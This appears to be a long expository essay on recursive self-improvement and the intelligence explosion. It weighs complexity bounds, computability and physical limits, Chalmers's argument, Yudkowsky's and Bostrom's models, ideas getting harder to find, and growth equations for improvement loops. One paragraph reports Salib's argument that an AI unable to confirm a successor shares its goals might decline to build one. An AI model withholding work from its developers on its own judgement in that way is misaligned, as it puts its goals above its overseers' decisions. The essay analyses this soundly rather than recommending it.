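Mahoney later proved a weaker bound, which does hold. Suppose program P₁ writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no chance and no outside data. To reproduce the nth program, it is enough to have P₁, the number n and a short instruction to run each program in turn until the nth appears. So, apart from small terms,

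complexity of Pₙ ≤ complexity of P₁ + log₂ n + a constant

The logarithm appears because writing down the number n takes about log₂ n binary digits. After a million rounds, the bound grows by only twenty bits, which is less than three letters of text take to store. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

But complexity is a poor measure of capability. A table of the best move in every possible chess position would be too large for any existing computer to store, but a fairly short program can define it by working backwards from finished games. The table therefore has low algorithmic complexity, yet a machine that had it would play perfect chess at once. Mahoney's bound ignores running time, which is much of what separates a useful program from a useless one. Conversely, the descendants of De Blanc's machine can grow more complex forever without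 getting better at anything.

The same gap undermines a shorter argument in Mahoney's post and Yampolskiy's survey. They argue that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be that intelligent, because it could reach the same answers by building the successor and asking it. This treats an ability the agent could gain later as one it has now, as if a medical student who will qualify in five years could already perform surgery. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* accepts that a machine can build only machines it could simulate given unlimited time, but adds that the finished machine may run much faster than the simulation.

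The bound also applies only if the chain takes in no outside data. Any data the programs take in adds its complexity to the right-hand side of the inequality, so later programs can be as complex as what they have learned. In his post, Mahoney estimated that human genes hold about 10 million bits, while the brain they build can learn about a billion. People get the rest from the world. An AI that reads, runs experiments or talks to users also gets information from the world, so the bound does little to limit it.

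### Classes of machines, closed systems and self-knowledge

Selmer Bringsjord, an American logician, argued in a 2012 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers that even one real step in the chain is impossible. Computer scientists sort machines into classes by which problems they can solve in principle. A simple vending machine is in a low class, and every ordinary computer is in a higher one, the class of Turing machines. Above these are hypothetical machines that could solve problems no computer can, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argues that a machine in one class cannot create a machine in a higher class. If greater intelligence means a higher class, an ordinary computer can never build a machine more intelligent than itself.

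The conclusion depends on that definition of intelligence, which there is little reason to accept. AlphaGo Zero runs on the same class of machine as a beginner's first Go program, which children can beat, yet it beats every human player. Yampolskiy reports a related argument by Jiří Wiedermann, who also thinks that machines will never escape the limits of computability but expects them to be much faster and more reliable than people at solving the problems people can solve. That would be enough for an intelligence explosion. Wang's *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement* describes a restricted type of recursively self-improving system that an ordinary computer can run.

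Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked instead what a closed system would need in order to keep learning. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), he argues that an agent cut off from outside input can master any desired skill if it meets three conditions:

- Its feedback is informative enough and agrees with what its makers want.
- Its experience covers enough different situations.
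- It has enough computing capacity and other resources.

AlphaGo Zero met all three for Go, with the rules as feedback and its own games as experience. For open-ended work such as research, the first two are hard for a system to meet without outside input. Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a system's opinion of its own work. They find that the self-improvement demonstrated so far follows this order. Experience can also shrink. If developers train each model mostly on the previous model's output, unusual material gradually disappears and the models get worse, an effect called model collapse.

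Schaul's conditions therefore show how a closed loop can fail, but not that it will. If one of them is not met, a laboratory can also open the loop by bringing in new data or human judgement.

Other critics doubt that a system can understand itself well enough to improve. Yampolskiy observes that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggests that a system might lose the ability to analyse itself as it grows more complex. He adds that a system's full model of itself would use up all its memory, leaving no room to record what the model does.

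In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. This shows that self-simulation is possible in principle. They call this ability introspection and conjecture that a system needs it to keep modifying itself without human help. In their view, current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because they can report on some of their own behaviour but cannot fully inspect or rewrite their own workings.

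Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a conjecture in a formal model, and they have no way to measure where it lies. Even if they are right about a single program working alone, a chain of successors can improve with less self-knowledge. People built today's models without being able to simulate their own brains, and an AI system could likewise improve a training program without understanding its own weights any better than its makers do.

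### Physical limits and lower ceilings

Physics gives the strongest reason to think that the chain must end. Every computer needs matter and energy, and its signals cannot travel faster than light. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A modern AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so the limit is more than 10³⁰ times higher. Nobody knows how to build anything like Lloyd's computer, which would have to run at about a billion degrees.

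A much tighter limit than Lloyd's applies to computers that erase information as they work, as nearly all do. At room temperature, erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a machine using one kilowatt can erase at most about 3 × 10²³ bits a second. Today's chips are still far from this limit, using thousands of times more energy per operation. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than the minimum for erasure.

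The speed of light also makes it harder to benefit from building a larger computer. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, and about 100,000 years to cross one as wide as the galaxy. A very large mind would have to think slowly or work as many separate minds.

Progress could stop well before it reaches any of these limits. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

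| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, and cannot predict chaotic events far ahead | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best algorithms and hardware still have only so much matter and energy to work with | Expansion beyond the solar system, which would be slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits | A different kind of computer |
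| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may waste much of its compute | A different kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Much knowledge is missing from the available data, especially what people never put into words | New experience and experiments |
| The starting system | The first AI may have weaknesses that stop the climb early | Help from people or a different starting design |

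The first ceiling is easiest to see in small, well-defined problems. Researchers have solved draughts, so extra intelligence cannot improve on perfect play. Science and engineering have no such limit in sight. Ord also expects the generation time to have a minimum, which would limit the speed of improvement even below the ceilings.

Most of the other ceilings depend on a particular technology. A system that had reached the limits of silicon chips might design a replacement, or it might not be clever enough to find one. The last ceiling would matter soonest. Its position can't be derived from a general theorem because it depends on the weaknesses of the AI that starts the process, so different systems might stop at very different levels. Yampolskiy suggested that, if intelligence has an upper limit, all self-improving systems might eventually converge on the same design, but Forethought's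 paper points out that an intelligence explosion could stall far below that limit.

None of these arguments gives a particular reason to expect self-improvement to stop near the human level. The theorems of Gödel, Löb and Rice apply to simple programs as well as highly capable ones, and the physical limits are the same for every machine. The best argument for a human-level limit concerns training data. A system that learns mainly from what people write, and from people's judgements of its work, may have little left to learn from them once it is as good as they are. That could happen in fields where quality is hard to check. It did not happen in Go, where the rules determine who wins.

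Human brains also evolved under restrictions that do not apply to computers. They have to fit through a birth canal, run on about twenty watts and work with slow nerve cells. Human intelligence evolved to a level that helped our ancestors survive, and that level is very unlikely to be close to the best physics allows. Yampolskiy himself thinks we are probably very far from the upper limits, and that a system approaching them would look superintelligent to us even though it would eventually have to stop improving.

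## Does each gain in intelligence make the next one possible?

A chain of AI agents, each designing a more intelligent successor, could stop long before it reaches a physical limit. If the agents at any level can design only their equals, the chain ends there unless people or other AI systems find a way past the obstacle. Each gain might also be smaller than the last, and how much that matters depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

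Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to a system's capability, and each later gain is a fixed percentage of the one before. The total gain is then:

| Rounds | Each gain 80% of the last | Each gain 100% of the last | Each gain 120% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 1,867 |
| 50 | just under 50 | 500 | about 455,000 |

At 80 per cent, the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points, while the other two totals have no limit. Shrinking gains can still add up to a large total. At 99 per cent, it would approach 1,000 points. In practice the percentage would also change from round to round, so a system's gains might grow for a while and then shrink.

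### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers, the philosopher whom Bringsjord was answering, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

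1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead would count, but a lack of ability would not, because counting it would make the conclusion almost empty.

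Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also appeals to the example of evolution.

The second premise relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to produce more intelligent ones. Having children is not such a method, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by trying harder. Brain simulation may not be one either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since developers can change something and run the training again.

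The third premise introduces the chain. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them.

- AI₀ can design a system that is δ more intelligent than itself, because it designed AI₁.
- AI₁ is δ more intelligent than AI₀, so its best design should be at least δ better than AI₀'s best.
- AI₁ can therefore design AI₂, which is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁, and the same reasoning applies to AI₂.

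The second step assumes the proportionality thesis, the premise that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument needs the same premise to get from its third step to its fourth.

Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, not every possible mind, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations, and the process could fail at any of them.

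### Where the chain could break

Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human intelligence is already near the maximum, or that people are just short of the level at which a designer can create something more intelligent than itself. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. A 10 per cent gain might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, which would keep the total gain small.

Chalmers still expects a 10 per cent gain to lead to a larger one, because small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is far too little evidence, because it comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were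 still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of intelligence itself. Thorstad is right, and Chalmers offers no other evidence for the thesis from the history of technology.

Chalmers can avoid part of the objection because he also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. This version requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build systems that program better still. It also requires improvements in that ability to improve others, such as scientific reasoning. If programming improved without limit but nothing else did, the explosion would be strange and much less important.

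Returns could also diminish if systems outgrow their ability to analyse themselves, as Yampolskiy suggested they might. If each successor has twice as many parts as its creator, the number of pairs that might interfere with each other roughly quadruples, so a designer that has become only twice as good may fall behind. Engineers limit this problem by dividing a machine into modules with few connections between them, but nobody knows how far that would work for a mind.

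In a journal symposium on Chalmers's article, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander made the stronger claim that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that artificial evolution and machine learning do not require such knowledge, and that people could simulate a brain before they understood it. But a designer that understands its own workings less and less may need more trials to find each improvement, which would slow the gains.

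Another contributor, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, argued that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit, as in the 80 per cent column above. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each step to be at least δ, so the question is whether an AI can always take such a step. McDermott also doubted that any method can be extended forever. Chalmers agreed that no single method was likely to lead from AI to AI++, but he expected more intelligent systems to invent new methods. Even if intelligence stopped rising, he thought greater speed and greater numbers of machines might make up for it, since a machine that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would still be far beyond us.

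Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium's 26 contributions concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it. He did report a good parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, because a good teacher's pupils do not reliably become better teachers, and their brains limit how much they can learn. An AI designer can change the learner's brain as well as the lessons, so an intelligence explosion might still happen. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot show that an explosion is likely.

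An AI might also be able to build a better successor but choose not to. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the factor most likely to prevent repeated self-improvement. Researchers usually assume that an AI would improve itself because greater capability helps with almost any goal, but Salib (2026) rejects that conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. An AI that cannot confirm that a successor would share its goals, as in the Löbian obstacle, has a reason not to build one. Its reluctance would matter less if developers could use it, or another model, to build the successor anyway.

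### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looks for evidence of how large the gains would be. He uses Turing's comparison to a pile of uranium. Physicists describe a pile by k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In Turing's terms, a pile with k below 1 is subcritical. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number is for intelligence that an AI reinvests in improving itself.

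If k is well below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work yield log₁₀(1,000) = 3 units of improvement. Adding these 3 units to the original thousand raises the yield to just 3.0013, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI research might grow steadily, like the world economy, but faster than today. Yudkowsky expects k to be far above 1, with improvements arriving quickly because the AI would not have to wait for new chip factories.

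His main evidence comes from human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, natural selection should have needed far longer for each stage than for the one before. Yet by his dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He admits the comparison is crude, since nobody can show that the two stages brought equal gains in intelligence.

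The growth of the human brain is a subtler clue that more intelligence remained useful as our ancestors became smarter. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with less energy, and further thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and put the energy to use elsewhere. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so more thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. This also counts against the idea that intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware, because our ancestors' brains never grew a hundredfold.

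Natural selection did not become any smarter over this period. Yudkowsky argues that if a blind process made steady gains, a designer that improved with each gain should make accelerating ones. He predicts "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that a mind too weak to improve itself much will stall, a mind above the threshold will improve faster and faster, and few will stay in between for long.

Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that it could not hide much. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, so natural selection would have lost most improvements with tiny benefits. But reproductive success is an unreliable measure of intelligence, because being slightly smarter than a rival may bring a large reward.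 Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees also comes from language, which lets knowledge build up over generations, and a species can invent language only once. At most, then, the fossils show that returns did not collapse between apes and humans, which leaves open what happens beyond human intelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom approached the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by separating effort from difficulty. In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, his formula appears as

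rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. The formula is true by definition, so any forecast depends on how the two quantities change. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise steeply after "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He also expects recalcitrance to stay low or fall.

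Crossover is hard to reach. The guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster for employees who spend half a per cent of their working time on searches. They would save 0.05 per cent of their time, so their next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which is a real feedback loop but too small to notice.

One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance has weakened, while another still applies. He thought a new human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading the whole internet. A participant in the guide's discussion asked why it would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers now train language models this way, so they have already taken much of that easy gain. Bostrom also suggested that developers could run the system on far more hardware, which they can still do if they can get the chips.

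In one version of Bostrom's model, recalcitrance falls as fast as intelligence rises, so intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. To support this, Bostrom assumed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into improving them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort has not been even roughly constant.

### Ideas get harder to find

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found research effort rising and research productivity falling everywhere they looked. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that, in an earlier version of their study,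 research productivity for semiconductors fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He argues that better researchers cannot avoid this decline because the remaining problems are harder, and that an AI would face the same problems.

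The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while the research effort rose about eighteenfold. Each tenfold improvement in chips therefore multiplied the effort needed to keep up that pace by only about 1.6. If tenfold better chips had also made each researcher twice as productive, the same number of researchers could have improved chips faster and faster. Yudkowsky argues similarly that if people could improve chips at a steady pace, researchers whose own speed rose with Moore's law should accelerate.

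Nobody has seen that happen, because better chips did not make human brains faster. New chip factories also became very expensive, and cleverer researchers would still have to wait for someone to build them. But the calculation shows that the loop can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Economists have tried to measure whether research capacity grows faster than that difficulty in AI software, where a new idea doesn't require a new factory.

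Thorstad's other objections concern how long rapid growth can last. If nine-tenths of a program's running time were eliminated, the program would still be only ten times as fast. He also cites a well-known model from 1960 in which the world's population, then growing at an increasing rate, would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. He concludes that anyone who predicts sustained, accelerating growth across several orders of magnitude needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not supplied it.

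This is a reasonable standard for a claim that large, but some defenders now make a smaller claim. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis that technology will progress rapidly for a period after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. Such a period could transform the world and still end well short of machines that exceed our intelligence as far as we exceed that of mice.

### Choosing a scale for intelligence

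Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in performance. His evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares computing power with performance in five fields.

| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo rating points |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points |
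| Weather | Three-day forecasts better by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success rate up by 43 percentage points |

Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying computing power by ten. If intelligence behaves like this, an AI gains only a fixed number of points each time it doubles its hardware, and soon cannot get enough hardware for the next improvement.

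Both hardware and algorithms improve. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance, and for 88 per cent in chess. They also mention a calculation that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, whereas in the 1990s it took a supercomputer to beat him. Computers and chess programs improved over the same decades, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically. An AI that found better algorithms would not need exponentially more hardware for every gain.

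Whether the gains look linear also depends on the scale. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Ten times the computing power gives a program a lead of 242 points, which by the standard formula means it should score about 80 per cent, or four points for every one its opponent scores. With a hundred times the computing power the ratio is sixteen to one, and with a thousand times it is about sixty-four to one. Each tenfold increase therefore adds the same number of rating points but multiplies the ratio of scores by about four.

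This reply works less well for the weather, because a degree is an ordinary unit and there is no good reason to rescale it. But weather gets harder to forecast further ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, and it isn't clear that designing AI is hard in the same way.

In 2010 Chalmers conceded that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limited it to scales that roughly match our intuitive judgements, but those judgements give little guidance about machines very unlike us. Few people would agree, for example, on how many times more intelligent computers have become since 1972. Thorstad observes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 that year to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent.

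For an improvement loop, the most useful measure of intelligence is how much AI research a system can do. One can estimate this from the number of human researchers it would take to match the system, or from how much sooner the next advance arrives with its help. Test scores are a poor substitute because the same five-point rise might let a system run experiments without human researchers or leave it as dependent on them as before.

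## When does an improvement loop fade, compound or explode?

An equation for an improvement loop needs a number, A, for how much AI research a system can do. In most recent models, A is the efficiency of the AI's software, so doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Whether the loop fades, compounds or explodes depends on how much faster A grows once it is large.

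### One equation, three kinds of growth

The simplest version of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is how fast A is growing at a given moment. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, a system that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If p is below 1, the speed less than doubles when A doubles, so the yearly percentage falls. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

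Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = e^(kt) when p is exactly 1, and otherwise

A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

The table shows three cases. Time appears as kt, so if k is 0.5 per year, kt = 10 means twenty years.

| kt | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 172 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | infinite |

With p = 1.1, the square bracket is 1 − 0.1kt, which reaches zero at kt = 10. Growth is singular in this case because A rises without limit as kt approaches 10, and the equation has no solution beyond that date. With p = 0.8, A never stops rising, but its percentage growth rate falls, and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before.

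In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) shows, to his own surprise, that any exponent p above 1 makes A infinite in finite time. An exponent closer to 1 only postpones the date. With p = 1.01, A becomes infinite at kt = 100. At kt = 5 it is only 169, compared with 148 for exponential growth, so the two curves look much alike for a long time.

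An earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), shows how an exponent of 2 could come from two ordinary trends. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to the world's knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. If computers also produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. With only one of the two trends, knowledge would grow exponentially.

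World population once followed an equation of this kind. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people make more inventions and better technology feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. The pattern fitted history well until about 1970. After that, output kept rising but no longer produced proportionately more people, which broke the loop. An AI loop might not have this weakness, because a company can turn better software into more AI researchers by running more copies.

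### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can observe p directly, so economists derive it from a model of research that Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the study of falling research productivity, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols describe why research gets less rewarding:

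- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is less than 1, so growth fades. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

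AI changes the equation because labour no longer depends on the number of people. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute C available to run them multiplied by their efficiency:

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the simple growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, meaning the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If it is 1.2, doubling the effort leads to 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which more than doubles the effort available for the next round.

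The columns of the table correspond to plausible-looking values of λ and β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.2 and p is 1.1, so A becomes infinite. Raising β to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 0.75 and p to 0.8, so growth fades.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Forethought paper that lists six ceilings on intelligence, uses r for the exponent, while Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the returns ratio. In the example just given, r would be 1.1 for Ord and 1.2 for Eth and Davidson. Readers can easily confuse the two measures without noticing, because growth changes from fading to accelerating at exactly 1 in both.

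Eth and Davidson explain the balance with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four, and so on. The number of papers needed for each further doubling also rises:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months taken |
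|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If the number of papers needed triples at each step while the workforce only doubles, progress slows. If the number rises by only half, each step takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the times add up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, when efficiency becomes infinite in the model. The returns ratio is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

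In Jones's model, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The returns ratio therefore determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. If the ratio is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last when λ is 1, and 87 per cent as long when λ is 0.3.

A fading loop can still be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI has taken over all of the research, the returns ratio is 0.7, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about thirty times more efficient in less than a year, and the slowdown would become obvious only after that.

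Research also needs compute for experiments. Davidson and Tom Houlden allow for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by replacing L in the equation with L^α C^(1 − α), where C is experimental compute and α is the share of the work that depends on labour. With C fixed, the exponent becomes 1 + λα − β. If α is a half, the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 no longer explodes, because p drops from 1.1 to 0.8. Estimates disagree on whether the real values put the ratio above 1.

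### Real loops come in rounds

Computer scientists wrote equations containing infinities long before economists took up the subject. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years, making further artificial scientists cheaper still.

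Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, calculated when the number of scientists would become infinite. It would take 4.6 years if people spent enough each year to buy, at the starting price, AI equal to the whole human field. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of AI.

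Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. Sandberg makes the same defence of such models, pointing out that Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities and physicists still use it where it works. Some economists have rejected any equation that gives infinite knowledge in finite time. That seems too strict, since a model can describe several decades well without being true forever.

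Ord raises a different problem, that the infinity may come from the type of equation. A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, so a system that gets slightly better immediately starts improving itself slightly faster. In reality, someone has to design the change, train the new model and put it to work before it can help with the next change. Capability therefore rises in steps, each taking one generation time.

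This makes a large difference. Take p = 2 and k = 1. In continuous time, A starts at 1 and becomes infinite at t = 1. Now suppose the system improves in rounds that each take one unit of time, and that each round adds A² to A. The values are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

At t = 1, when the continuous version is infinite, A is 2. It later grows very fast, but even with a faster formula it would be finite after every round, because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

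Infinity at a finite date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total.

Generation times that shrink towards zero are not enough to meet the first condition. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. The second condition is easy to meet. Adding a single point each round is enough, and so are gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

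Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, the gains are enormous, but A never becomes infinite. If instead the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, growth is singular, and A becomes infinite after roughly a hundred years, which is the total length of all the rounds.

Ord illustrates the first condition with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the total is

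2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed becomes infinite after four years. But the twentieth doubling would have to take about two minutes, including the design and manufacture of the chips. Suppose that no round can take less than a month:

| Doublings completed | Speed | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
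| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about a million | just under 48 | 61.5 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 48 | never |

The first five doublings are unaffected. After that, speed doubles once a month, so growth is exponential. Speed never becomes infinite, but computers are still a million times faster a little over five years after the start, compared with four years in the original version.

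A round of improvement seems almost certain to need some minimum time. Ord points out that the shortest loops, such as improving a scaffold, cover only a small part of what makes AI better. A fixed model that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes and have to wait for a slower loop to supply a better model. Eth and Davidson's toy example leaves out this minimum, since it reaches infinity at eight months only if new versions can replace old ones in no time.

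### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity at any date. If a system improves by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it will be about 310 times better after a year, whereas a steady 10 per cent a month would make it about three times better. This growth is super-exponential, but the total improvement is finite in every month, so rising percentages alone do not show that growth is singular.

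The equation dA/dt = kA^p cannot produce this pattern, because every p above 1 leads to infinity. Other equations can. Suppose there are A researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Then

dA/dt = kA log A

and A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. It is a narrow escape, though. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the infinity back.

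If each round adds more than a proportionate gain and rounds have a minimum length, growth is super-exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. This covers a wide range of cases, and Ord calls it the default. The time A takes to double can shrink towards zero while the length of a round stays the same, because each round contains more and more doublings. Measuring doubling times is therefore not a substitute for measuring how long each round takes.

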